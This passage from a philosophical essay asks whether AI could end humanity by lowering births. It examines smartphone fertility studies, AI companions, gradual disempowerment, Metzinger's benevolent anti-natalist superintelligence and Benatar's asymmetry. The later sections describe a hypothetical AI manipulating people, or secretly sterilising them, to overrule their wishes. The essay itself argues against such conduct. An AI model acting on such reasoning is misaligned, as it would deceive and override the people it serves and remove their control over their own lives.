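If the iPhone did lower births, it may not have done so by replacing human company. Myers and Hooper propose that it displaced time with friends, gave people pornography as a substitute for sex, or made information about contraception and abortion easier to find. Americans aged 15 to 19 spent 141 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 43 in 2024, but Dowd notes that the figures were fairly flat during the years of the study. The share of women aged 15 to 19 who had had sex in the past month hardly changed between 2002 and the late 2010s, while contraceptive use at last sex rose from 84% to 94%. The estimated effect on births was also about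 as large for married women as for unmarried women, which is surprising if the phone mainly stopped couples from forming. If births fell because people had better information about contraception, AI companions would not repeat that effect, though they could still displace human company.

### Tipping points in social life

A second study used a different method. *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) looked at 128 countries and found that teenage births began to fall faster at about the time smartphones and mobile networks spread. In England and Wales, conceptions among under-18s fell by 1.3% a year before 2007 and by 8.9% a year afterwards. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo think phones sped up a decline already under way. The economist Theodore Joyce, quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Smartphones Might Be Playing a Role*, is unconvinced by either study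 and points out that US teenage births have been falling since the 1990s.

Within the United States, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo used the higher cost of building phone masts in rugged terrain to study how 4G coverage affected teenage births. They estimate that counties with 10 percentage points more coverage had a fall in teenage births about 10 percentage points larger between 2003 and 2018. This method works only if ruggedness affects births through digital infrastructure alone, but rugged counties are also poorer, and controlling for income shrinks the estimate by about 65%. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo leave income out because they think better coverage raises it, in which case controlling for it would hide part of the effect. That is a legitimate reason, but the estimate is much less credible if rugged counties are poor for other reasons.

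Unlike Myers and Hooper, they found no response among women aged 25 and over. But they measured each age group against its country's overall birth rate, and most babies have mothers over 25. This comparison would miss a fall that affected all ages equally.

Their explanation is that people want to be wherever their friends are. Let m be the share of a group that socialises by phone. Meeting in person is worth α(1 − m) + θ to someone, where α is the value of having others there and θ is that person's own taste for company. The phone is worth β + δm − p, where β is its basic usefulness, δ is the value of having friends on it and p is its price. The person chooses the phone if

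θ ≤ β − p − α + (δ + α)m.

As m rises, the right-hand side grows, so each person who switches gives others a reason to switch too. If δ + α is large compared with the spread in people's tastes, a small drop in price can tip almost the whole group from meeting in person to meeting by phone. The exact condition is that δ + α, multiplied by the peak density of θ, exceeds 1.

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo don't apply their model to AI companions, but it is easy to adapt. A companion works just as well if nobody else has one, so δ would be close to zero. With their illustrative values, the quantity that must exceed 1 for tipping would fall from 2.5 to about 0.8, so people would drift away from each other's company gradually. But α would remain, because each person who stayed at home with a companion would leave one fewer person for others to meet, including those who never used one.

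Fewer teenage births also don't necessarily mean smaller families, since women can have children later. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo calculate that American women born in 1990 had 1.62 children on average by age 33, and that at 2023 birth rates they would have about 0.38 more. That would bring their average to 2.0, a modest decline from 2.16 for women born in 1975.

### Whether customs could keep up

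Smartphones give some support to the idea that products change faster than people can respond to them. The first iPhone had no App Store, and Instagram arrived only in October 2010. Myers and Hooper published their estimate 19 years after that iPhone went on sale, when the device they had studied was long obsolete. AI companions could change even faster, because a company can update the model behind an existing app without selling a new device.

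Some people have resisted such technologies. US states have passed laws to keep children off pornography sites, and Axios reports that Character.AI settled several lawsuits from families whose children had died by suicide or been otherwise harmed after using its app. Hess notes that among the Amish, the groups with the highest fertility avoid phones completely. If such communities also refused AI companions, the companions could greatly reduce births without ending the species.

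### Ways AI could raise births

AI could also help people find partners. In *What If Smartphones Aren't Killing Romance — but Saving It?* (2026), Follett cites Stanford research showing that more than half of new US couples in 2021 met online, and argues that losing phones and dating apps would now make it harder to form couples. Bumble plans to replace swiping with AI matchmaking in some markets, and a company called Keeper AI says that one in ten of its first dates leads to marriage. That is an advertising claim, and people who sign up for a service aimed at marriage are unusually keen to marry. Follett also acknowledges that couple formation has declined in many countries, so better ways to meet have not been enough to prevent the decline so far.

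Cheaper childcare would remove another obstacle. Hess hopes that robots will eventually share the work but thinks no robot can yet replace a human babysitter. Even if one could, the effect on births might be small. Myers and Hooper cite a review of about two dozen studies which found that raising child benefits by 10% of household income increases birth rates by 0.5 to 4.1%. If robot childcare were worth the same to parents, a fertility rate of 1.6 would rise to 1.67 at most. A robot that got up at night and gave parents their evenings back might be worth much more. But free time could raise or lower births, because people could spend it with children or with an AI companion.

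Better fertility treatment would help people who want children and can't conceive, including those who started late. Artificial wombs would spare women pregnancy and birth, though not the years of care that follow. Together with robot childcare, these technologies could let far more people raise children without a partner. Someone could then be devoted to an AI companion and still have two children, so births would not necessarily fall if fewer people formed couples.

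### Whether the choice is free

If AI companions do reduce births, a person who says "I don't want children" after ten years with an AI partner may mean it, but a company shaped that wish while making money from it. Equivalence theorists see nothing bad in the absence of humans but can object to how it comes about, so it matters even to them whether the company's influence made the choice unfree.

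Television is a useful comparison. Hess describes how Brazilian soap operas showed small families and birth rates fell as viewers came to want the same. Broadcasters made money from these programmes, yet few people would say that a Brazilian woman's choice to have two children instead of five was unfree. So a choice isn't unfree merely because a product sold for profit changed what someone wanted. Parents, churches and governments shape the wish for children too. South Korea has spent roughly $270 billion since 2006 on encouraging births, and if outside influence were enough to make a choice unfree, a couple who had a baby because of that campaign would not have chosen freely either.

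Contraception is a commercial product too, but it mostly helps people act on wishes they already have. Hess argues that it also changed those wishes, leading people to marry later and less often. Even so, someone who takes a pill to avoid pregnancy knows what it is for, whereas an AI companion could affect its user's family life without any such decision. ProMarket's *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy. It Was a Phone* (2026), written by one of the iPhone study's two authors, suggests how phones might do this. A device that holds attention can make the alternative to relationships slightly easier, hundreds of times a day, until the chances to meet someone run out, without turning anyone against relationships. This is the author's interpretation, and the county data can't prove it.

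If that is how it works, people may still want a family after they have lost the chance to have one. Follett notes that most single young adults still hope to marry. Someone who wanted children at 25 and still wants them at 45, but spent the years between with an AI companion, did not choose childlessness the way someone who never wanted children did. But many of the births that phones may have prevented would have been unintended births to teenagers and women in their early twenties. Some of those women may be glad not to have become mothers then, and they can still have children later.

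A companion's maker also has a conflict of interest that a broadcaster or a contraceptive manufacturer does not, because it loses a subscriber if the user falls in love with a human and cancels. A companion could learn that its user wants children and still steer the conversation away from dating, even if no one at the company intended to reduce births. The user's choice would be much freer if the company disclosed what it had trained the companion to do, and if the companion helped a user who wanted a partner to look for one. A user who understood all this and still preferred the companion would have as good a claim to have chosen freely as the Brazilian viewer.

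That would settle the matter for the user, but not for everyone else. People who refuse AI companions may still find fewer potential partners because others have accepted AI companions. They have not consented to this and get no companion in return.

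## An economy that no longer needs people

AI could lower births even among people who want children and refuse AI companions, by taking away their wages or raising the price of food, housing and other things a family needs. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues explain how people could lose their economic and political influence in small steps, without any AI seizing power. They think this could end in extinction, though they don't discuss birth rates.

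### How people could lose their influence

Economies and governments now serve people fairly well, and Kulveit and colleagues think the main reason is that both need people. US workers have received around 60% of national output as pay for over a century, and companies make what households want because households have that pay to spend. If AI does the same work for less money, households lose that pay, and companies have less reason to produce for them. A company that insists on human staff, or on human approval of every decision, loses business to one that doesn't. Few people will spend years learning a job they expect a machine to take, which speeds up the change.

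Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States built schools and widened the vote partly because they needed skilled workers and willing recruits. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial example of what happens when that need weakens, since their rulers can pay off the army and the elite and give less attention to everyone else. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines could still hold elections, but it would risk little by ignoring the voters, and it would have no soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

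Culture has depended on people too. Beliefs that badly harm the communities holding them have tended to disappear along with those communities. If AI systems write and spread most of what people read and watch, a harmful belief can survive even if the people who hold it do not thrive. For example, a norm against having children usually declines because its followers have no children to teach it to, but AI systems could keep teaching it to other people's children.

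The three losses reinforce each other. Voters who lost their wages could demand a share of the wealth AI produces, but they would then rely for income on a government that no longer needed them. Companies could spend their AI profits on lobbying against limits on AI. By the time most people wanted to change course, they might have little money, no jobs to strike from and votes that made little difference. This could happen without anyone intending it, and Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

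### How this could reduce births

Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich through shares or government payments but have less and less say. That wouldn't prevent anyone from having children. In the more severe one, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so necessities become unaffordable while entertainment in virtual worlds stays cheap. Children need space, food and heating, which would all become more expensive. A government that didn't expect to need workers or taxpayers would also have no financial reason to pay for schools or child benefit.

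An economy that no longer needs people could affect groups that AI companions can't reach. The Amish can refuse phones, but their farming communities nearly double every generation and have to keep buying land. If machines made land too expensive for them, they would have to stop growing or find another way to live. They could still survive at the size their existing land supports, so they would die out only if they lost that land too, through taxes or seizure.

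Prices high enough to stop all births would probably also starve many adults, and the extinction would then count as a massacre. For humanity to end without violence, raising children would have to be unaffordable everywhere for about half a century, while adults could still afford to live to old age. A government could produce this result by giving each adult an allowance that covered only one person, but prices alone seem unlikely to do so in every country.

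Kulveit and colleagues also quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 50% chance that humanity gradually hands control to AI and dies out as a result, with the last people most likely dying between 2040 and 2050. Childlessness can't cause extinction that fast. Critch instead has pollution, resource depletion and war in mind.

### What happened to the horses

American horses are the usual example of a population that lost its economic use. Olmstead and Rhode (2001) report in *Reshaping the Landscape* that the number of horses and mules on US farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell below 3 million by 1960, as farmers bought 4.5 million tractors. Horses and mules, on and off farms, ate the produce of 93 million acres of cropland in 1915 and only 5 million by 1960.

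Most of the decline came from breeding. Olmstead and Rhode track a ratio they are tempted to call "Dobbin's q":

q = price of a grown horse / cost of raising a foal.

When q is below 1, buying a horse is cheaper than raising one, and breeders cut back. A lasting 10% fall in q reduced the number of foals relative to the herd by about 7 to 9%. Around 1930, breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals a year needed to keep the herd's size steady. That shortfall of some 650,000 a year was larger than the herd's average annual decline during the 1930s, about 465,000. The herd's average age also rose, from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935.

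But owners had many of the animals killed. Figures in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) add up to about 3.4 million slaughtered in federally inspected plants from 1940 to 1958, mostly for dog and cat food. That equals 30% of the fall in numbers over those years, reaching 49% in 1956. Slaughter accounted for a smaller share of all the animals lost, because foals replaced some of them. But the count leaves out animals killed elsewhere, and it starts only after the herd had already shrunk by about 12 million.

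Horses lost nearly all their economic value but survived because enough people with money were fond of them. The United States had 5.3 million horses in 1999, and people kept almost all of them for recreation.

The comparison with humans fails in several ways. Horses owned nothing, couldn't vote and had no control over their breeding. In 1920 the country had more than 8 million geldings (castrated males) and only 129,000 stallions. People decide whether to have children, and most parents in rich countries don't have them for profit. In those countries a child costs its parents far more than it will ever pay them, so if Dobbin's q determined human births, they would already be close to zero. The comparison works better for governments, which get a return on schools and child benefit when children grow up and pay taxes.

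### What robots have done to births

Evidence from industrial robots suggests that automation changes who has children more than how many are born. *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility* (Anelli, Giuntella and Stella, 2024) found that in US regions more exposed to robots, men lost some of their income advantage over women, and divorce and cohabitation rose. Married couples had fewer children and unmarried women had more, which left overall fertility unchanged. *Industrial Robots and Regional Fertility in European Countries* (Matysiak, Bellani and Bogusz) found that robots tended to lower fertility in heavily industrial regions and in those with less educated populations. Fertility may have risen in prosperous, well-educated regions.

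The most detailed study, Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy's *Technological Change, Labour Markets and Family Behaviours in Sweden* (2026), follows individuals by linking Swedish population registers for 1994 to 2017 with the number of robots in each industry. The table gives the change in the rate of first births associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of robots in a person's industry.

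| Situation | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| In work, basic education | +1% | −6% |
| In work, secondary education | −3% | −1% |
| In work, higher education | +3% | +5% |
| Out of work, last job in an industry with robots | −10% | −9% |

Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy repeated the analysis using robot adoption in the same industries in Finland, to separate the effect of robots from other changes in Swedish industries. The reductions for people out of work grew to 12% for women and 17% for men, though the women's figure is imprecise enough that the true effect could be zero. Few people were out of work, because most displaced workers found other jobs, often worse ones. The researchers conclude that robots contributed almost nothing to the fall in Sweden's fertility rate from 1.98 in 2010 to 1.43 in 2024.

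In the same data, women in work had first children at 1.8 times the rate of women without work, and men in work at twice the rate of men without it. We can't use these ratios to predict births in a world where nobody works, because being unemployed in Sweden means being poorer than one's neighbours and often less settled. If no one had a job, being without one might not put off a potential partner.

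There is much less evidence on AI. It hasn't yet displaced workers on a large scale, so any effect on births through lost jobs is probably still small. In *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, Adserà (2025) suggests that AI could lower births by lengthening working hours or making jobs less secure, but could also raise them by improving fertility treatment and taking over housework. In one survey she cites, 65 AI researchers estimated that within ten years machines could take over 44% of the time people spend on housework, but only 28% of the time they spend on care.

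More time at home does seem to encourage people to have children. Davis, Aksoy and colleagues (2026), in *Work from Home and Fertility*, asked American women aged 20 to 39 how a lasting change in their ability to work from home would affect their plans. Gaining it raised the number of children they planned by 0.15, and losing it lowered the number by 0.10. The researchers also estimate that the lasting rise in home working since the pandemic led to 68,000 extra US births in 2024. These women still had jobs, so the result shows how flexible time affects people with an income. If AI gave people free time but took away their pay, the extra time would tend to raise births while the lost income would tend to lower them.

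### Why a shrinking population might cause no alarm

At present a shrinking population threatens to make the survivors poorer, which gives governments a reason to act. The economist Charles Jones described one form of this threat in a model published in 2022. People produce ideas, and ideas raise living standards. In the simplest version, knowledge grows at a rate g = aN, where N is the population and a is a constant. If the population shrinks by a fraction η every year, knowledge never stops growing completely, but it approaches a ceiling of

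(today's knowledge) × e^(g₀/η),

where g₀ is today's growth rate. With growth of 2% a year and a population shrinking by 1% a year, the ceiling is e², or about 7.4 times today's level. Jones also allows for ideas getting harder to find. If every doubling of knowledge makes further growth eight times harder, the ceiling is only 1.9 times today's level. Living standards then stagnate while the population dwindles towards zero.

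Machines that do research would remove this ceiling. With M machine researchers, each as productive as a person, growth becomes g = a(N + M), and it can continue even as N falls to zero. If machines also did the other work, they would reverse the financial case for births. Suppose they produce $100 trillion a year regardless of population, and everyone gets an equal share. Each extra child would then make everyone else slightly poorer. Eight billion people would receive $12,500 each, and four billion would receive $25,000.

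Parents would still want grandchildren, and many people would still care whether their nation or religion survives. But these concerns exist now, and they haven't brought fertility back to replacement anywhere for long. If finance ministries stopped worrying about low birth rates, there would be less pressure to raise them.

AI systems that served people faithfully might not raise the alarm either. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines humans who devote themselves to ants. In one version, they build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters, but they don't know what to do when a disease strikes because they have never studied anything beyond their tasks. In another, they identify the fungus responsible, but their duties don't include fighting it, and they have more free time as the colonies collapse. In a third, they may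 act on what they know, but only in ways ants could recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the colony and never develop an antifungal.

Conitzer argues that ants could not give useful instructions to beings who understand far more than they do. Falling births are easier for people to understand than a fungus is for ants, and people could ask an AI for help with them. The likelier problem is that nobody would ask. An AI that did whatever each person wanted could keep serving a shrinking population well, because the size of the next generation isn't something any one person requests.

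### Ownership, votes and resistance

People may own the machines, and if shares in AI companies were spread widely enough, for example through pension funds, falling wages wouldn't have to make anyone poor. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would preserve people's power. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats kept having heirs after they lost power, because having children takes enough income and secure enough property to raise them, not control of the economy.

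Voters could also demand transfers while their votes still count. Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own. They expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that give up growth to protect their citizens may fall behind countries that don't. But competition is a weaker objection to child benefit than to a ban on automation, because supporting every child would take a much smaller share of an economy's output if AI made that economy ten times richer.

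Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, leaves out resistance. Every feedback loop in the paper makes matters worse, whereas people in real societies notice what is happening, organise and fight back. They may even react to changes they only expect, as depositors do when they empty a sound bank because of a rumour. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that AI surveillance could stop protests before they grew. That is a serious worry, but it assumes that resistance starts only after governments have automated their police.

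People are much more likely to resist job losses than falling births. Workers who lose their jobs know it at once and know whom to blame, but no one is there to protest a birth that never happens. If the fight over jobs secured people a good income, it would also protect those who wanted children. But the fight could turn violent, and Jedlička thinks major conflict is a real possibility that gradual scenarios leave out.

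### Harm without a culprit

The number of horses and mules in America fell by 23 million as millions of farmers bought tractors, which worked better. No one decided that this should happen, and hardly anyone thinks the breeders who raised fewer foals did something wrong. If humanity dwindled in the same way, with each company and each couple making a sensible choice, it is unclear whether anyone would have done wrong.

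An outcome can be terrible without anyone having done wrong, as when an earthquake kills a million people. We would normally call the end of humanity a wrong as well as a loss only if someone could and should have acted differently.

Individual companies and couples have a good excuse. A company that refused to automate would lose its customers to a rival, and humanity would be no better off. Governments acting together have a weaker excuse because they could change the rules for everyone. The philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that people who take part in an unjust system share a responsibility to change it, even if none of them deserves blame. Her example was a single mother who can't find an affordable home, although no landlord or employer has mistreated her. A couple who can't afford the child they want would be in a similar position.

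If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people gradually lose the power to change course, so those who live early in the process bear the most responsibility. The last generation might be unable to do anything, but their great-grandparents would have had working elections and published warnings. They could have been negligent without intending harm. How negligent they were would depend on how believable the warnings were at the time, and Jedlička thinks forecasts of this kind are unlikely to come true.

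It also matters why the births stopped. If people wanted children and couldn't afford them, they suffered a serious loss, so even an equivalence theorist would call the extinction bad. If they were rich, free and content to have none, it would be hard to name anyone alive at the time who had been wronged.

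## A superintelligence that decides humanity should have no more children

AI companions and automation would lower births as a side effect, but a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks) could end them deliberately, perhaps out of kindness. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagines such a system in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017). Anti-natalism is the view that having children is always or usually wrong.

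### Metzinger's thought experiment

The AI in Metzinger's story respects the values people gave it. It has no hidden goals and has not misunderstood its instructions. People accept that it reasons better than they do about ethics as well as science. It also understands their minds better than they do, including the ways evolution has led them to deceive themselves.

People want as much happiness in the world as possible, and the AI accepts this aim. But it finds that living creatures suffer, and fail to get what they want, far more often than they realise, and that hardly any life contains as much good as bad. It also finds that suffering is more than the opposite of joy, because a person in pain feels an urgent need for change and a loss of control. Most people already sense this difference, since they think helping someone who is suffering is more urgent than making a happy person happier.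 The AI concludes that people's own values, once made consistent, put preventing suffering above creating joy.

In Metzinger's scenario, the AI reasons that no one can suffer from not existing, so non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth. People can't see this because of what he calls existence bias, a drive to go on existing at almost any cost, so the AI decides to act for them. Metzinger doesn't say what it does next, though he later imagines it gently trying to convince people.

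Metzinger doesn't assign the scenario a probability and calls it a "cognitive tool". Most warnings about AI concern systems whose goals clash with human survival or whose makers specified the goals badly. He wanted to show that greater compassion than people have could also lead an AI to conclude that humanity should end. The AI only works out what follows from values people already hold, and he doesn't assume there are moral facts for it to discover.

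The weak point is the step from urgency to priority. Let H be the happiness in a life, S the suffering, and k the extra weight that suffering deserves. The life is worth starting if

H > kS.

The common intuition that suffering is more urgent than happiness supports giving suffering a weight, k, somewhat above 1. A life with three times as much happiness as suffering counts as a loss only if k exceeds 3. An AI that only minimises suffering in effect sets k to infinity, so one toothache outweighs eighty good years. Few people would recognise this as a consistent version of what they believe.

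With a modest k, the argument depends on the claim that most lives contain more suffering than joy. Metzinger admits that this may be false, or that people could make it false through meditation, new drugs or changes to the brain, perhaps with the AI's help. He calls this alternative Scenario 2. He adds that wild animals would still suffer even if every human became a "vegan Buddha". Ending human births would not stop that suffering either.

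Existence bias also makes the AI's claim hard to test. The best evidence against the claim is that most people say they are glad to be alive, and the AI dismisses this as a symptom of the bias. The AI could still be right, but it would need evidence that doesn't depend on people's overall judgments of their lives, such as records of how they feel from moment to moment.

### Gloor's reply

In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*, Lukas Gloor thinks existence bias is a useful concept and sees good reasons to give suffering priority, but argues that there is no uniquely correct way to teach an AI ethics. If the AI infers people's values from their choices, it can never conclude that they are biased, because the choices define the values. If it works out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent, the answer depends on which of their conflicting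 wishes the designers tell it to keep. An anti-natalist verdict would then partly reflect the designers' own judgement. Gloor also objects that Metzinger considers only how lives feel and leaves out the goals that give them meaning.

People would have to decide in advance whether the AI may reach such a verdict. If they forbid it, they can never learn whether their wish to continue is a bias, but if they allow it, they may get an answer unrelated to what they care about. Gloor suggests that people might accept the risk if the AI could eventually persuade them by argument alone, "without trickery". Gloor prefers an AI that looks for a compromise between different people's values. Universal anti-natalism would most probably not win broad enough support, whereas Scenario 2 might.

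This undermines the AI's authority, but it doesn't show that the verdict is wrong. It also assumes, as Metzinger does, that no moral facts exist independently of what people value. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) considers what would follow if such facts existed. The philosophers Müller and Cannon admit that objective morality might prescribe human extinction, and remark that it would then make little sense to call extinction a "risk". Designers who could choose the AI's values would have to decide between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

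### Benatar's asymmetry

Metzinger's AI reasons that future beings are better off not existing because they can't suffer from their non-existence. But they can't benefit from it either, so the AI needs another reason to call it better. An argument in the philosopher David Benatar's *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) could supply one. He claims that the absence of pain is good even if no one is there to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone misses out.

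| | If a person exists | If that person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Its presence is bad | Its absence is good |
| Pleasure | Its presence is good | Its absence is not bad |

On the first row, never existing is better. On the second, Benatar thinks existence has no advantage, because someone who never exists can't miss the pleasure. It follows that coming into existence is always a harm, even for someone whose only misfortune is a pinprick. A life with no pain would be neither better nor worse than never existing. So Benatar's asymmetry, unlike Metzinger's argument, doesn't depend on how much people suffer. Scenario 2 would answer it only if it removed all pain.

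Benatar supports the asymmetry by pointing to judgements it would explain. Most people think we have a duty not to create a child who would suffer terribly, but no duty to create a happy one. We feel sorry for people suffering in a distant country, but not for the happy people who might have lived on an empty island.

Critics have attacked almost every part of the table, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* recounts. David DeGrazia explains the first judgement without the asymmetry, by arguing that duties not to harm are stronger than duties to benefit and that people should be free to decide whether to reproduce. Thaddeus Metz would make the table symmetrical by calling the absence of pain "not bad" and the absence of pleasure "not good". Elizabeth Harman objects that "good" changes meaning, because the absence of pain may make the world better but isn't good for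 anyone when no one exists.

Ben Bradley's objection is the most serious. He argues that if pleasure is good, it has to be better than no pleasure. Existence then has an advantage in pleasure, which could outweigh its disadvantage in pain. Unlike most critics, Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, accepts the asymmetry but denies that it makes never existing better.

Without the asymmetry, Benatar would have to show that lives contain more bad than good. He argues for this separately, pointing out that people remember good experiences more readily than bad ones, get used to misfortune, and judge their lives by comparison with their neighbours'. These biases are well known, but they show only that lives are worse than people think. If someone rates their life at 8 out of 10 and it is really a 6, it still contains more good than bad.

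### Arguments from harm and consent

An AI could also reach an anti-natalist conclusion without claiming that human lives are bad. Benatar's "misanthropic" argument is based on the harm people do. By the figures he cites, humans slaughter over 63 billion land animals and about 104 billion aquatic animals a year. They also wage wars and damage the environment. He argues that we have a duty, unless something outweighs it, not to create new members of a species that causes so much suffering. But people could stop farming animals, and a superintelligence could presumably make that easier. The argument therefore supports ending births only while people continue to cause great harm.

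Another argument concerns consent. Suppose you break a man's arm while pulling him from a car that is about to explode. He couldn't consent, but he surely would have. Now suppose a millionaire drops gold cubes, each worth $1 million, on a crowded island, and one breaks a woman's arm. She may be glad of the money, but the millionaire had no right to injure her to make her richer. Some anti-natalists think having a child is like dropping the gold, because it imposes harm on someone who was in no danger and didn't agree to it. DeGrazia replies that parents impose burdens for the sake of pure benefits all the time, as when they push a child to practise the piano.

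### Killing-extinction and dying-extinction

Benatar still does not approve of the massacre. He distinguishes killing-extinction, in which something kills the members of a species until none remain, from dying-extinction, in which they die natural deaths and no one replaces them. He defends only dying-extinction, because killing cuts lives short and usually wrongs the victims. This is consistent with his view that no life is worth starting, because he thinks most lives, once started, are worth continuing.

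Benatar worries more about the path to extinction than about extinction itself. If births stopped at once, the last people might have nobody to grow their food or nurse them. He therefore considers "phased extinction", in which people have a limited number of children so that fewer live through the end. In his example, births are at 75% of replacement, or about 1.6 children per woman, which is the current US rate. That rate would produce about 12 billion more people and take some 1,500 years to bring the population down to 5,000. A rate of half a child per woman would produce about 1.2 billion more people and take 300 years. He thinks each of those births harms the person born, and he is unsure whether phasing would reduce the total harm. If machines could do the farming and nursing, there would be less reason to phase births out.

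Dying-extinction, as Benatar defines it, need not be voluntary. A species dies out in the same way whether its members choose not to have young or are prevented from having them.

### Four ways to end births

Suppose the last child is born next year, machines look after everyone, and the last person dies at about 120. The AI could have caused this in several ways.

| What the AI does | Whom it wrongs | Whether an equivalence theorist can object |
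|---|---|---|
| Persuades everyone with sound arguments | Nobody | No |
| Manipulates people into not wanting children | Everyone it manipulates | Yes, if violating someone's autonomy is bad in itself |
| Pays people to remain childless | Nobody, if they can afford to refuse | Only if they can't |
| Secretly makes everyone infertile | Everyone who could have had a child, then or later | Yes |

Torres imagines a superintelligence convincing the whole world that Benatar's asymmetry is true. People stop having children, and the species dies out over about 120 years. If the AI used honest arguments and nobody suffered, Torres thinks equivalence theorists would not object. Further-loss theorists would still consider it a disaster, because the same future would be lost.

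Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, criticises Torres for basing an argument on an imagined superintelligence without evidence that anything like it will exist, and warns that vivid threats can distract people from more likely ones. This is a good reason not to treat the example as a forecast, but it matters less when the example is used to test whether extinction would be bad even if everyone chose it freely.

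Persuasion alone would probably fail, because even a small unconvinced minority could keep having children and repopulate the Earth. Metzinger predicts that humanity would go to war with an anti-natalist superintelligence rather than accept its conclusion. An AI that insisted on zero births would therefore have a motive to use means other than persuasion.

The superintelligence could manipulate people without lying. It might show a couple child mortality statistics the night after a friend's child died, tell an anxious woman about the worst births on record, and hide contented families from all of them. One test for manipulation is whether the method would still work if people knew how the AI had chosen what to show them. Much manipulation would stop working, unlike a sound argument. A company that sells AI companions may turn people away from parenthood as a side effect of pursuing subscribers,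 but this AI would do it to end births.

If the manipulated people lived long, contented lives, an equivalence theorist who counted only suffering and early deaths would find nothing bad in the process, but one who thought it bad in itself to take a decision away from someone could object strongly.

Payment is more open. If machines produced $100 trillion a year, the AI could offer each of the world's roughly two billion women of childbearing age $10,000 a year to remain childless, using a fifth of that output. This is a genuine offer if those who refuse can still afford to raise a family. If the AI controls the economy and people need the money to eat, it works as a threat. The offer also leaves people freer if they can later change their minds and stop taking the money. Some people would refuse even a fair offer because they want children more than any sum, so payment is as unlikely as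 persuasion to bring births to zero.

### Why secret sterilisation wrongs billions

Making everyone infertile in secret would avoid the problem of holdouts. It would also cut no life short, so it would count as non-violent and as dying-extinction. Yet it would wrong more people than any crime in history. Whether to have a child is one of the decisions that most shape a person's life, and the AI would take that decision from everyone young enough to face it. It would wrong even those who never wanted children, because they could no longer change their minds.

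An equivalence theorist could also object to the suffering this would cause. Couples who badly wanted a child would try for years, and some would blame themselves or each other, before anyone understood what had happened. All of them would have to live with being the last generation. If the AI also removed the wish for children, much of this grief would disappear, and an equivalence theorist who counted only suffering and early deaths would have little left to object to. Most people would think removing the wish made the wrong worse, which is a reason to count violations of people's rights as bad even when nobody minds them.

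The AI's best defence would be that it was protecting children. Police may stop a parent from beating a child, and if existence is always a serious harm, the AI could claim to be preventing something similar. But the police protect a child who already exists from something that hardly anyone disputes is a harm. The AI would be overruling billions of people because of an argument that most philosophers who discuss it reject. Even Benatar, who thinks early abortion and contraception are moral duties, doesn't want the law to enforce them, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

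The AI also could not claim that people would have agreed to be sterilised. The man in the car would have agreed to lose the use of an arm for a few weeks to save his life, but a person whom the AI sterilises gets nothing in return. If the AI answered that people would agree once they were free of existence bias, it could treat every refusal as a symptom of that bias, and nobody could ever refuse it anything. Anti-natalists who object that children never consented to being born have particular reason to reject an AI that sterilises people without their consent.

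### Agreeing with something far cleverer

Even open persuasion raises doubts about consent if the persuader is vastly more intelligent than its audience. A gap in knowledge doesn't rule out consent by itself. Patients can consent to operations they barely understand because they can ask another surgeon, look up how earlier patients fared and take their time. People persuaded by a superintelligence to stop having children may have no independent expert to ask, and they would have no earlier case of human extinction to examine.

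Anyone can follow Benatar's asymmetry, which fits in a table with four cells, but it is harder to know why people believe it. If the AI could have convinced the same audience of the opposite just as easily, their agreement is evidence of its skill and almost no evidence about whether the argument is good. If philosophers who had rejected the asymmetry for years all accepted it within a week of talking to the AI, the cause could be a decisive new argument or the AI's skill at persuasion.

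People could make their consent more trustworthy by having an equally capable AI argue the other side, publishing everything both systems told anyone, and waiting years before acting. They could also avoid irreversible steps. If they had no children for a decade, they could still change their minds, though some women would by then be too old. These precautions wouldn't guarantee a correct answer, but people would have good reason to distrust a persuader that resisted them.

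### Whether one generation can decide for the species

Even if every adult freely agreed to have no more children, they could speak only for themselves. A girl born in the last year of births could not make that choice until she grew up, and she could change her mind for decades afterwards. Extinction would therefore be voluntary only if the last children born grew up to make the same choice as their parents, and everyone kept to it for as long as they could have children. Secret sterilisation would take the decision away from the youngest before they were old enough to make it.

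People who never come into existence can neither consent nor object to this, and most equivalence theorists would say that nobody's consent is missing. A further-loss theorist might compare the living to the trustees of a museum, who may resign but may not burn the paintings. On that view, if everyone alive agreed, the AI would have wronged none of them, but the loss would be just as large. An equivalence theorist would reply that burning the paintings wrongs visitors who will exist anyway, whereas there would be no visitors after the last person's death.

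## Universal infertility and what the last generation loses

Although people who never exist can't miss anything, the last generation might. Their loss is easier to see in a case where no AI sterilised them. Suppose everyone on Earth becomes infertile tonight, nobody caused it, and no treatment ever works. Nobody falls ill or dies early, and the last of today's babies dies of old age in about 120 years. No one has killed or deceived anyone, so anything bad about this ending must lie in how the last people live or in the absence of humans afterwards.

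### Scheffler's infertile world

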